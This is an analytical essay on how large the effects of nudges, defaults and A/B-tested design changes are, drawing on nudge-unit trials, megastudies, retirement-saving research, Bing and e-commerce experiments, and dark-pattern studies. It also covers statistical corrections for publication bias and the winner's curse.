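The largest effect in the collection comes from a 2004 study in which Diliberti and colleagues secretly varied the size of a baked pasta dish in a university cafeteria. On five days customers got the usual portion, and on five others they got 50% more at the same price. They ate more pasta on the days with larger portions, with a d of 3.08, almost twice the d for the height difference between American men and women.

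Much of the large d comes from the outcome measure. Everyone who cleared the plate had eaten the same amount, so intake varied very little within each group, which makes d very large. An extra 100 calories gives a d of 0.8 if the standard deviation is 125 calories, but 3.1 if it is 32. When Schimmack used calories from the whole meal, which varied more, d was about 0.80.

That effect is still large, but a bigger portion is hardly a nudge. Customers got 50% more food for the same price, which changed what was on offer, and the smaller portion limited how much people could eat. Barbara Rolls, one of the researchers, told Data Colada that "There was no nudging involved in the study." Other structure nudges in the collection change the consequences attached to an option. Some of the largest effects may therefore come from changes that are not subtle, because they alter the options or their terms.

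### The ceiling for someone who can choose

The corrected estimates put the ceiling on the average effect at a d of about 0.14 to 0.24, or an increase of 4 to 7 percentage points in a choice that 10% of people would make without a nudge. The ceiling could be higher if true effects are as skewed as Schimmack suspects. The average matters most to someone who has to pick a nudge without comparing alternatives first, like a ministry that can afford only one version of a letter.

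A company that can test many nudges and drop the failures benefits from variation in their effects, even if the average effect is zero. With a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.32, one nudge in twenty would exceed d = 0.57, an increase of 17 percentage points from a 10% starting rate. The same calculation gives only about 0.02 for incidental cues (priming), where the standard deviation was below 0.01.

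The gain from a search is smaller than the 17 points suggest. The spread in the meta-analysis covers very different interventions in settings as varied as canteens, bedtimes and insurance forms. A shop that tests 1,000 wordings for one button works within a single setting, and the wordings could easily differ from each other far less than a default differs from a reminder. The gain depends on that narrower spread, which the published studies do not estimate.

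Published nudge studies are also not much help in choosing a nudge. In a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people, the average effect again fell to roughly zero after correction, according to *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025). The synthesis also found no feature that reliably distinguished the nudges that work. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that researchers cannot yet predict whether a given nudge will work, do nothing or backfire in a new setting. This is a serious obstacle for a policymaker who relies on the literature, but less so for a company with enough visitors to run its own tests.

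## Nudge trials at scale, and the special case of defaults

When governments test nudges on their own citizens and keep every result, publication bias cannot inflate the average. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses complete records from two American "nudge units", teams that use behavioral science to improve government services. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mostly with cities. Across 126 randomized trials involving more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points.

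### What the nudge units tested

The units ran 165 trials between 2015 and July 2019. DellaVigna and Linos kept those that were randomized and had a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated. They left out financial incentives and changes to defaults. The remaining trials tested 241 nudges, most of them emails, letters or postcards. In one trial, service members got either the usual email about re-enrolling in a savings plan or a simpler, personalized one that stressed what they stood to lose and laid out the steps.

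On average, 17.3% of people in the control groups did what the agency wanted, so an increase of 1.4 points is a relative lift of 8.0% and a Cohen's d of just under 0.04. The standard error is 0.3 points, so the true average effect is probably between about 0.8 and 2 points.

A typical nudge did less than that, with a median gain of 0.5 points, and a quarter of the nudges gained 0.06 points or less. In their *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"*, DellaVigna and Linos report that 48% of the nudges had a significant positive effect and 5% a significant negative one. Most effects fell between −2 and +8 points. Reminders to pay a sewer bill and emails asking residents to set up automatic payment of city bills produced some of the largest gains. A website redesigned to attract applicants to a city board had a negative effect.

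A single bell curve fits these results badly, so DellaVigna and Linos used two. About 78% of the trials belong to a narrow curve centered on 0.35 points, and the rest to a much wider one centered on 5.1 points. The second group accounts for about four-fifths of the overall average. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that roughly 6% of nudges add more than 10 points, although the width of the second curve is very uncertain. Schimmack suspected a similar lopsided pattern in the published studies, but missing studies could not have produced the pattern in these trials.

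Not all of these nudges were subtle. For 61% of them, the control group received no message in the experiment, so the nudge included the arrival of a letter or email that people could see was meant to get them to act. For the other 39%, the control group also received some communication, which comes closer to a test of wording and design. The average gain was 1.34 points for these nudges and 1.42 for the rest. Better wording may therefore have about as much effect as an extra message, but the two groups of trials also differed in other ways.

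### Why journal articles report six times as much

DellaVigna and Linos applied the same selection rules to studies from two earlier reviews of published nudge research.

| | Nudge units | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 126 | 26 |
| Nudges | 241 | 74 |
| People | 23.6 million | 505,337 |
| Average starting rate | 17.3% | 26.0% |
| Average gain | 1.4 points | 8.7 points |
| Relative lift | 8.0% | 33.4% |
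| Median number of people per nudge | 10,006 | 484 |
| Median effect a trial could reliably detect | 0.8 points | 6.3 points |

The last row accounts for much of the gap, because small studies that reach significance exaggerate small effects, and journals seem to have published mostly significant results. The strongest result was just above the significance threshold in nine of the articles and just below it in only two. Using a selection model, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result was about a tenth as likely to be written up and published as a trial with one.

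Correcting for publication bias lowers the journal average from 8.7 to 3.9 points. That 4.8-point drop is 66% of the 7.3-point gap between the two samples, though this estimate is rough, with a standard error of 26 percentage points. The share is 77% when the model also includes the kind of nudge used in each trial, and DellaVigna and Linos summarize the range as about 70%. In a 2020 draft, they had concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap.

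Their simulations show how small samples and selective publication together inflate the average effect. If journals had filtered the nudge units' trials in the usual way, the average would have risen from 1.4 to 2.4 points. If the trials had also been as small as the academic ones, the average would have reached 3.35. Small samples alone would have left it at 1.4, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out when every trial is counted.

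Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges themselves. Researchers delivered 28% of the journal nudges in person, compared with fewer than 1% in the nudge units. In-person nudges had larger effects, an advantage that an online shop cannot easily copy. Having an academic on the team made no apparent difference, as federal trials that had one averaged 1.0 points.

Some of the journal data were also wrong. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson of Data Colada looked up the largest effects and found that the top three came from a single study in a Swedish supermarket. Someone dressed as an employee stopped shoppers on their way to the bananas and told them that the eco-labeled ones cost no more than other brands. This appeared to raise the eco-labeled share of sales from 25% to 76%, but the 25% came from the previous week's sales, not from a randomized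 control group. The fourth-largest effect came from a study by Brian Wansink, whose university had found him guilty of misconduct. The seventh, a gain of 27 points, combined nudges in school cafeterias with new recipes from a professional chef, and the schools had differed by 21.6 points before the experiment.

DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked the 37 largest effects, found only one more study that they might have to exclude, and lowered the journal average to 6.4 points. They had estimated from the uncorrected data that publication bias explains 70% of the gap, so the true share could be different. The nudge units' average does not depend on the journal data, but Data Colada's objection to averaging very different interventions applies to both samples.

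### Many nudges in one sample

DellaVigna and Linos think 1.4 points understates what behavioral science can achieve, partly because an agency can test several versions of a nudge and adopt the best. Megastudies show how much the effects of different versions vary within a single setting, which the published nudge studies could not. In a megastudy, researchers randomly divide people from one large population among many interventions, run them at the same time, and measure the same outcome for all of them.

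*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) used this design with 61,293 members of the American gym chain 24 Hour Fitness. It compared 53 four-week programs with a control condition. About 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one paid small rewards to members who returned after missing a workout. Only 8% of the programs had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Impartial judges failed to predict which programs would do best.

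These programs were more than nudges, since even the simplest one combined planning and text reminders with a reward of about 22 cents per visit, according to Penn Today. Clearer Thinking reports that this basic package added about 0.14 visits a week. The average across all the programs was 0.166, so the ideas behavioral scientists had designed to improve on the basic package added less than one visit every six months, on average, to the basic package's effect.

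The best program's lead is also doubtful. *Making megastudies more effective* (Bowen, Green and Simmons, 2022) reanalyzed the data to allow for the winner's curse. A conventional 95% interval for the best program's effect has a lower limit of 0.2 extra visits a week. Intervals that account for its having been the best of 53 put that limit at 0.07 or slightly below zero, depending on the method. *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) points out that the best program was statistically distinguishable from fewer than half of the others. It also notes that the effects of programs based on social norms, meaning information about what other people do, ranged from 0.345 more visits a week to 0.030 fewer. Knowing that a program used social norms would therefore have helped the gym little in predicting whether it would work.

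### Forty-one ways to suggest a flu shot

Text messages are a cleaner test, because the versions differ mainly in their wording and timing. A megastudy by Milkman's team compared 19 texts sent to patients of two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. Without a text, 42% of patients got a flu shot. The texts raised this by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the best text appeared to raise it by 4.6.

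Bowen and colleagues tested that result by simulating 19 people flipping identical coins that came up heads 44.1% of the time, matching the average vaccination rate among patients who got a text. Each person flipped about as many times as there were patients per text. The luckiest of the 19 typically appeared to beat a 42% coin by 4.0 points, although the true difference was 2.1. Most of the best text's lead could therefore be luck. The statistical model that best predicted held-out data shrank the differences between the texts by 85%, which would leave the best text with a gain of about 2.5 points. Bowen and colleagues also cite later research in which the winning wording did no better than telling patients that a vaccine was available.

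The second flu megastudy was much larger. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 texts on 689,693 Walmart pharmacy customers. According to *A guide to megastudies*, the organizers asked roughly 100 behavioral scientists for proposals, received more than 30 designs and selected nine, which produced the 22 texts. Every text raised the vaccination rate compared with sending nothing, by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 6.8% in relative terms. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that the most effective texts told customers a flu shot was "waiting" for them and reminded them more than once. Neither experts nor laypeople had predicted which text would work best.

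This time the differences between texts were mostly real, but they came largely from repetition. Ten of the 11 most effective texts reached customers on several days, while ten of the 11 least effective reached them on only one. When Bowen and colleagues compared only the 11 repeated texts, their models shrank the differences by 72% to 100%, so they could not tell which wording was best even with data on more than 300,000 people.

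After correction, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points in the Penn and Geisinger study and 0.5 in the Walmart study. If the effects of new wordings followed bell curves of that width, the best of 1,000 would gain about 3.5 points over no message, and finding it would take an enormous sample. That gain is far smaller than the spread across all published nudges would suggest, but it may be too low for other settings. In the wider of the two groups of nudge-unit trials, DellaVigna and Linos estimated, very imprecisely, that the effects of nudges within the same trial had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The texts also came from people with similar training, and an automated search might try messages that none of them would have thought of.

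People's predictions do little to narrow the search. Bowen and colleagues cite research in which individual behavioral scientists picked the more effective of two interventions 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nudge-unit staff estimated the average effect more accurately than academics did. In DellaVigna and Linos's survey, the median practitioner expected the units' trials to produce a gain of 1.95 points, while the median academic expected 4.0.

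*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, published in 2024 by Milkman and another team, covered CVS Pharmacy customers in 65 American metropolitan areas who had not had the latest COVID-19 booster. Nudging people with text reminders increased vaccination, but adding the offer of a free ride to the pharmacy did not increase it further. Lack of transport was apparently not the reason most of them had gone without the booster.

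Some nudges change when people act more than whether they act. Patel, Fogel and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence*, sent texts with a reserved vaccination date to employees of a health system that required COVID-19 vaccination. Compliance was 4.9 percentage points higher than in the control group after two weeks, but the difference was no longer significant after four weeks, near the deadline. A two-week trial would have made the texts look more useful than they were.

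### How defaults work

DellaVigna and Linos excluded one trial because it changed the default, meaning "which outcome happens automatically if an individual remains passive". The trial covered 1.3 million people, and its two versions gained 9.4 and 11.2 points, seven to eight times the average of the other nudges. A prebooked vaccination appointment is not a default in this sense, because a patient who does nothing stays unvaccinated.

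The effects of defaults also vary widely. The three default trials in the journal sample, which covered only 548 people, had effects of −0.1, 3.9 and 91 points. In one published experiment that Simonsohn and colleagues describe, economists registering for a conference could pay a fee to offset the carbon emissions of their flights. Of those who had to opt in, 39% paid, compared with 44% of those who had to opt out.

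Defaults work partly because people put off the effort of switching, and partly because some people take the default as a recommendation. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) reproduces workers' savings behavior with a model in which changing their contribution costs them the equivalent of about $250 in money, time and effort. In the model, a new employee who would gain less than that by switching now keeps the employer's default. Defaults should therefore have the most influence when a choice seems unimportant or can wait, and less when the wrong option quickly becomes expensive.

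Retirement saving is the best-known use of defaults. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a tax-favored savings account, and often match what employees contribute. With automatic enrollment, a new employee contributes unless she opts out. The share of plans run by the investment company Vanguard that used automatic enrollment rose from 5% in 2005 to 56% in 2021, according to *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023). Some plans add auto-escalation, which raises the contribution every year unless the employee objects.

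Defaults have very large short-run effects on participation. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes automatic enrollment as having a "powerful impact" on whether people join. Earlier research on auto-escalation found that about 25% of employees signed up when they had to ask for it and about 85% stayed in when it was the default, a 60-point difference that no reworded letter has come close to matching.

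### What is left after a few years

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied how much extra money people end up saving at nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, auto-escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. The new rules covered only new employees, so the researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the same balance, after subtracting withdrawals and forfeited employer money.

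Early studies extrapolated from the first year, which suggests that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income. The full calculation gives 0.6%, a reduction of 77%. InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find* reports that the estimate for automatic enrollment alone fell from 2.2% of income to 0.6%. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports a fall from 3.5% to 0.8% for both policies together. On a salary of $50,000, automatic enrollment would add about $300 a year.

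One reason is that many employees without a default catch up by joining the plan or raising their contributions on their own. Most of the increases made by auto-escalation would have happened anyway. In data from more than 100 American plans and a British panel, Choukhmane likewise found clear gains after 12 months and much smaller ones after 36. The default did reduce inequality in savings, however, so people who would otherwise have saved little gained more than the modest average.

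Another reason is that more people opt out than the early studies assumed. The 85% figure came mostly from data that ended before the first scheduled increase. In 21 plans with auto-escalation, Choi and colleagues found that only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

The rest of the loss happens when people change jobs. In Vanguard plans with automatic features, 52% of new employees left within three years. Those who leave early often forfeit some of the employer's matching contributions, and people in the study withdrew 42% of their balances as cash when they left. If their next firm uses auto-escalation, they start again at the lowest rate.

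Nine firms are a small sample, and a higher share of employees in Vanguard's plans, about 63%, accept auto-escalation. Under generous assumptions, substituting Vanguard's rates raises the estimate for both features from 0.8% to 1.1% of income, still less than a third of the original 3.5%. Laibson told PLANSPONSOR that the automatic features are "a net positive" for workers but are "not producing long-run wealth formation".

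Not every default's effect fades like this. The effect on retirement savings shrinks because employees have years to change their contributions, quit or take the money out. A pre-ticked box that adds travel insurance to a plane ticket has to work only once, and the company keeps the sale unless the customer later asks for a refund. The long-run results for retirement saving are so a poor guide to one-time purchases, and the short-run gains of about 10 points in the nudge-unit trial may be a better one.

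### Is a visible default subtle?

A default leaves the options and their terms the same, so whether it counts as subtle depends on what people notice. Some employees see the deduction on their payslip, assume they would have chosen it anyway, and never think about the form they did not fill in. For them, the default is as subtle as a button's color. It is not subtle for others, who know the company enrolled them and stay because leaving is a nuisance.

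Both kinds of employee look the same in the data, so enrollment figures cannot show how much of a default's effect is subtle. Choi and colleagues suspect that employees in their sample rejected auto-escalation more often than Vanguard's because the date of each increase was more noticeable to them. If so, drawing attention to a default weakens it, and defaults work partly because people don't think about them. But the comparison is between different firms with different rules, and 43% still accepted the first increase.

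It seems fairest to treat defaults as a borderline case with a separate upper limit. A default can shift a choice by 10 percentage points among more than a million people, and in some settings by 60 or more, but we can infer little from this about the effect of a message's wording. A company also needs little AI to exploit a default, because most choices have only a few possible defaults and the profitable one is usually obvious. Software could increase the effect by choosing a different default for each person, or by finding the moments when people are least likely to change it.

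## What companies find when they A/B test small changes

The two American nudge units ran 165 trials in about four and a half years. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues report in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026) that Microsoft alone now runs around 100,000 A/B tests a year. They have reviewed thousands of experiments at large companies, and typically see relative lifts of less than 1%, rarely more than 2% or 3%. A few small changes have had much larger effects, and some designs that hide a price or make refusal difficult have had even larger ones.

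### How a testing program works

Someone who uses Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is usually in many experiments at once. Software randomly assigns users to groups separately for each experiment, so the other experiments affect both groups in a test about equally. By 2013, Bing was running over 200 experiments at a time, which combined to produce millions of live versions of the site, according to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues' *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*.

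After a week or more, the system compares the two groups on hundreds or thousands of measures and flags the significant differences. Kohavi and Thomke write in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) that Bing tests about 80% of proposed changes this way. Engineers also test the system itself by comparing two identical versions. About 95% of these comparisons should find no significant difference, and if fewer do, something is wrong with the software or the statistics.

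Companies must also decide how to measure success, and the obvious measure can be a bad one. If Bing shows less relevant results, people search more and click on more ads, at least until they switch to another search engine. An automated system that kept every change that raised ad clicks that week would gradually ruin the product. Bing's managers therefore chose to minimize searches per task and maximize the number of tasks people bring to the site.

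Like the nudge units' records, a company's database includes failed tests, so it avoids much of the publication bias. It is incomplete because teams drop some ideas before testing them. Outsiders also see only what a company releases, and the individual tests that become public often have impressive results.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, discuss a typical case, a newsletter's report that a new web page had raised sign-ups or sales by 337%. Twelve of 75 visitors to the new page had converted, compared with 3 of 82 visitors to the old one. The researchers had worked on tens of thousands of tests at companies such as Amazon and Airbnb and had never seen a lift anywhere near that size. They calculate that a test this small would detect a realistic improvement only about 3% of the time. If a third of ideas really work, which is optimistic, then out of 1,000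 such tests about 10 would correctly detect an improvement and about 17 would find one that did not exist. That means 63% of the statistically significant improvements would be false.

### Rounded buttons

Rounding the corners of a button raised its click-through rate by 55%, from 7.2% to 11.2%, in an experiment that Biswas, Abell and Chacko published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2023. The experiment covered 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2% lift from a starting rate of 7.2% would take 516,325 users in each group.

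They repeated the comparison on three websites, those of the theme park SeaWorld Orlando and two Norwegian retail chains.

| Website | Users | Clicked, square | Clicked, rounded | Relative lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 919 visits | 7.19% | 11.18% | 55% |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million | 47.13% | 47.21% | 0.16% |
| Obs-BYGG (home improvement) | 2.3 million | 5.43% | 5.45% | 0.29% |
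| Obs (general goods) | 2.0 million | 10.07% | 10.14% | 0.73% |

None of the three new results is statistically significant. The 95% interval for SeaWorld is about −0.1% to 0.4%, and the upper limits for the Norwegian sites are about 1.4% and 1.6%. Rounded buttons may therefore have a small effect, but these results rule out an effect close to the published one.

Practitioners had expected a small effect. Before the results came in, Kohavi's team polled 87 people who had each worked on more than ten A/B tests. Their median prediction was a lift of 0.1%, and the highest was 8.2%.

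### The distribution of results at Bing

The gain from searching through many changes for the best ones depends on how much their effects vary, which a test of one button can't show. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues used Bing's records to study this variation in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), asking whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare, unpredictable successes. Their earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), gives the figures for 1,466 experiments with an average of about 19 million users each. The main outcome is Bing's "success rate", the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for, as judged from their behavior.

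| Measured change in success rate | Relative lift |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.001% |
| Width of the middle half of results | 0.036% |
| Standard deviation | 0.063% |
| Largest fall | −0.220% |
| Largest rise | 1.525% |
| Average standard error of one experiment | 0.029% |

The average change had almost no effect. The middle half of the results varied about as much as they would by chance alone, so for many of these ideas, even 19 million users were too few to show whether they helped or hurt.

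The largest rise was 1.525%, which is 24 standard deviations above the average. If the results had followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the largest rise among the 1,466 would have been around 0.2%. That one experiment accounts for about 40% of the variance in the whole collection.

Azevedo and colleagues estimate that effects on Bing's success rate have a fat tail, meaning that very large effects are much more common than a bell curve would predict. On a bell curve, doubling an effect from three to six standard deviations above the average makes it more than a million times rarer. In the tail they estimate for Bing, doubling an effect makes it only about 2.2 times rarer. A few ideas therefore produce most of the benefit. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the study as finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the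 gains. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), a follow-up by Azevedo and three of his co-authors, cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay too.

The best result is large only compared with the others. If 70% of searches had succeeded before the change, a 1.525% lift would have raised that to about 71.1%. Bing is also a special case because its engineers had been improving it for years. The easy gains were probably gone, and a newer product might have more room for large effects in either direction. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing results to every setting, and extrapolating the tail past the largest measured effect is even riskier.

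The success rate also measures usefulness, not persuasion. People willingly go along with a change that helps them find what they want, so a large gain is little evidence that a similar change could get them to do something they don't want to do. Lasting behavior changed less. On two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important, the largest measured rises were 0.67% and 0.43%, and the estimated tails were much thinner. These measures are also noisier, so the tests could easily have missed a modest real effect.

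### Large wins from small changes

Bing's best-known successful A/B test began with an employee's suggestion in 2012 to display ad headlines differently, a change that the design collection GoodUI classifies as a test of longer titles. Managers gave the idea low priority, and it sat for more than six months until an engineer noticed how little code it needed. Within hours of the test's launch, revenue was so high that it triggered an alert for results that look too good to be true. Such alerts usually mean a bug, but this one did not. Kohavi and Thomke report that the new headlines raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, without harming the main measures of user experience.

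Suppose users had clicked on an ad in 5% of searches. If the whole 12% increase came from extra clicks at the same price, the rate would have risen to 5.6%, which is six more clicks per 1,000 searches.

In another test, with about 900,000 British users, Microsoft made the link to its email service open in a new browser tab. Clicks on the MSN home page rose by 8.9%, and a repeat test with 2.7 million Americans gave similar results. Hardly any users would connect their later clicks with how the email link had opened. The likely explanation is that the home page was still open when people finished with their email, so going back to it took less effort.

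A change in text colors was the closest Bing came to a large effect from something people could barely see. Slightly darker blues and greens in the results helped people find what they wanted more often and faster. Microsoft's designers were skeptical, so the company repeated the test with 32 million users and got similar results. It expected the new colors to raise revenue by more than $10 million a year, or about a third of 1% of Bing's revenue of over $3 billion. Speed has a comparable effect. In tests with artificial delays, every tenth of a second changed revenue by 0.6%.

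These wins are famous because they are rare. According to Kohavi and Thomke, only about 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing have positive results. Across Microsoft as a whole, a third of ideas help, a third make no difference and a third do harm. People are also bad at predicting which ideas will help, as the neglected ad headline, the gym programs and the flu-shot texts all show. This is a reason to expect automated search to find some improvements that human designers would have dismissed.

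### Online shops and news headlines

Results from one search engine may not carry over to online shops, where the goal is to get people to spend money. In 2017, Browne and Jones analyzed 6,700 e-commerce experiments run through Qubit, a company that sells software for testing and personalizing websites. They sorted about 2,600 of them into 29 kinds, according to a Korean summary by PPSS. The table combines figures from that summary and from InternetRetailing's *Personalisation and optimisation hold key to significant ecommerce growth*.

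| Change to the shop | Average lift in revenue per visitor |
|---|---|
| Scarcity: pointing out that stock is low | 2.9% |
| Social proof: showing that other people are buying | 2.3% |
| Urgency: a time limit or countdown | 1.5% |
| Product recommendations | 0.4% |
| Page redesigns | 0.2% |
| Colors | 0.0% |
| Button design | −0.2% |
| Navigation | −0.2% |
| Button wording | −0.3% |

The cosmetic changes had no benefit on average. More than 90% of all the experiments changed revenue by less than about 1.2% in either direction, so there were few large gains and losses to cancel out in the averages.

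Even scarcity messages, the best category, had a small effect. If 3% of visitors normally bought something and the whole 2.9% lift came from extra purchases, the messages would add fewer than one buyer per 1,000 visitors. VentureBeat's *Analysis of 2 billion user stories explains how to compete with Amazon* (2017) presents the lift as impressive when scaled up to all of a shop's visitors.

Qubit had a commercial interest in these results. Its software displays the kind of message that did well, and simpler testing tools are mostly used for the kind of change that did badly. Still, Kohavi and colleagues cite a review of 1,001 tests by another testing company, Analytics Toolkit, which also found that the typical effect was tiny. The median lift was 0.1% and the average was 2.1%. As at Bing, a minority of large results pulled the average far above the median, although small samples could have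 exaggerated some of those results.

Scarcity and social-proof messages are less subtle than a button's color because they openly give people a reason to buy. They are closer to open persuasion, or to lying if they are false. So although these messages sell best, they are not good evidence for the power of unnoticed cues.

Where an offer appears also matters. *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices*, which also combines tests from many firms, found that price promotions work best early in a visit and shipping promotions work best on product and checkout pages. Offering a discount isn't subtle, but moving it from the front page to the checkout can be. Amazon raised its annual profits by tens of millions of dollars when it moved credit card offers from its home page to the shopping cart.

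Changing a headline's wording can affect whether people click on a story, a decision that takes almost no time or effort. Upworthy, an American website known for its emotional headlines, routinely showed readers different headlines for the same story and kept the one that drew the most clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains records of 32,487 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015. Robertson and colleagues (2023) used these records in *Negativity drives online news consumption* and found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. Readers clicked about 1.5% of the time, so one more negative word produced roughly one extra click per 3,000 showings. Two headlines can differ in many such features at once.

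### Hidden fees and dark patterns

The largest well-documented effects come from designs that most people would call unfair. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) analyzed an experiment on StubHub, an American ticket resale site. Some users saw the full price from the start, while others saw the site's fees added only at checkout. Users who saw the fees late were about 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more.

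Part of the extra money came from people choosing better seats, which had looked cheaper than they were. Experienced users also spent more, though they presumably knew fees were coming, so ignorance of the fees can't be the whole explanation. Blake and colleagues think that showing fees late also makes tickets harder to compare, and that buyers have already settled on a seat by the time they see the total.

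At a site where 2% of visitors bought tickets, a 14% increase in buyers would add fewer than three per 1,000 visitors. For a company, that is still a very large gain, about five times the average benefit of a scarcity message.

"Dark patterns" are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make by confusing them, hiding information or making it hard to refuse. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested dark patterns of two strengths on roughly 2,000 American adults. After a survey about privacy, they offered participants an identity-protection plan of doubtful value.

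In the control group, people could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. The mild version labeled acceptance as "recommended" and replaced the decline button with one for other options. People who clicked it had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. Acceptance rose to 25.8%. The aggressive version added several pages about identity theft, which people could not skip until a timer ran out, and a confusingly worded final question. Acceptance rose to 41.9%.

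These gains of 14.5 and 30.6 percentage points are far larger than any in the tests of button shapes and colors. The setting probably contributed, as participants were answering a survey, not shopping, and many may not have cared much about the offer. They also saw it only once, from an organization they had no continuing relationship with. The aggressive version, unlike the mild one, made people noticeably angrier, which would matter more to a business that depends on repeat customers.

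In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Loaded language and claims about other people's choices had moderate effects, and messages urging people to act immediately had no detectable effect. That last result is consistent with the Qubit data, because a relative lift of 1.5% or 2.9% would raise an acceptance rate of about 15% by less than half a percentage point, which is too small to detect in an experiment with a few thousand people.

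### Which effects depend on going unnoticed?

One way to sort these results is to ask what would happen if users knew what the designer had done. Someone who learned that Bing had darkened its link colors would probably go on using it as before, since the darker color makes text easier to read and nobody has a reason to resist that. The new browser tab is similar, because people who dislike it can close it. Both changes go unnoticed, but their effects do not depend on secrecy.

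In the StubHub test, showing the fee late worked at least partly because it hid the full price at first. Buyers in the other group saw the full price from the beginning and compared tickets differently. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of layouts that hide nothing important.

Obstruction can work even when people notice it. People who have to wait through a countdown before they can say no know they are being delayed, and some of them get angry. They give in because refusing takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Others mean to refuse but are misled by a trick question. Adding time and trouble to one option makes it harder to choose, so the aggressive version is well outside the definition of a subtle change.

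The mild version is harder to classify because its "recommended" label is an ordinary nudge, but its extra screen and request for a reason add a little effort and some embarrassment. The mild version's 14.5-point effect is somewhat larger than that of the default change in the nudge-unit trial. It is perhaps the best evidence that several small pressures together, without outright deception, can shift an unimportant decision by more than ten points. The experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the label alone.

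Changes to appearance alone usually have effects of well under 1% in relative terms. Nearly all the larger effects came from changes to something that mattered to the user, such as how much effort an action took, how prominent an ad was or when the real price appeared. An optimizer set to maximize sales would tend to move toward hidden fees and offers that are awkward to refuse unless somebody forbids them, because those designs sell more.

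### Why winning tests add up to too much

Small lifts could still add up, and companies like to report the total. *The inequality of A/B testing* describes a conversation that its author considers familiar to every testing team. The team reports that it ran 100 experiments and launched 23 changes, whose measured effects add up to a 28% improvement. An executive replies that sales per visitor have fallen slightly since last year. The team blames the market and says things would be even worse without its tests.

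Some of the missing 28% may be due to the market, or to changes that overlap or wear off. But even without those effects, the sum would be too high because of the winner's curse. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that each truly raise sales by 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.3%. It launches the ones with a significant positive result, which requires a measured lift of about 0.59%. Around five changes will pass. Their measured lifts will average 0.71%, so the company will report a total of about 3.7%, but the true total is about 0.5%.

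Lee and Shen studied this problem at Airbnb and in 2018 published a correction for the total. If a test has a true effect θ and a standard error σ, and the company launches the change when the measured effect exceeds c, that test adds on average

σ × φ((c − θ) / σ)

to the overestimate, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Adding this up over all the tests gives the expected error in the total. In the example, each test contributes 0.032 percentage points, and 100 of them contribute 3.2, which is the difference between the reported and the true total.

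The sum includes the 95 tests that failed, because each could have been launched by luck. A company therefore needs records of its failed tests to make the correction. Nobody knows the true effects, so Lee and Shen use the measured effects instead and estimate the remaining uncertainty by repeated resampling.

Their method corrects the total but not the individual results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Meta that corrects both. It multiplies each measured effect by a number between 0 and 1, which is smaller for noisier tests and for tests with unremarkable results. Ordinary shrinkage, the kind Maier and his co-authors applied to nudges, reduces all equally precise results by the same proportion, even a rare huge one that is probably real.

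For example, suppose the standard error is 0.3% and true effects typically vary by about the same amount. Ordinary shrinkage would halve every measured lift, turning 0.6% into 0.3% and 3% into 1.5%. Meta's method would reduce the 0.6% lift to about 0.33% but the 3% lift only to 2.9%. Mudd and colleagues report that Meta's method had less bias than existing methods in simulations and on Meta's own experiments.

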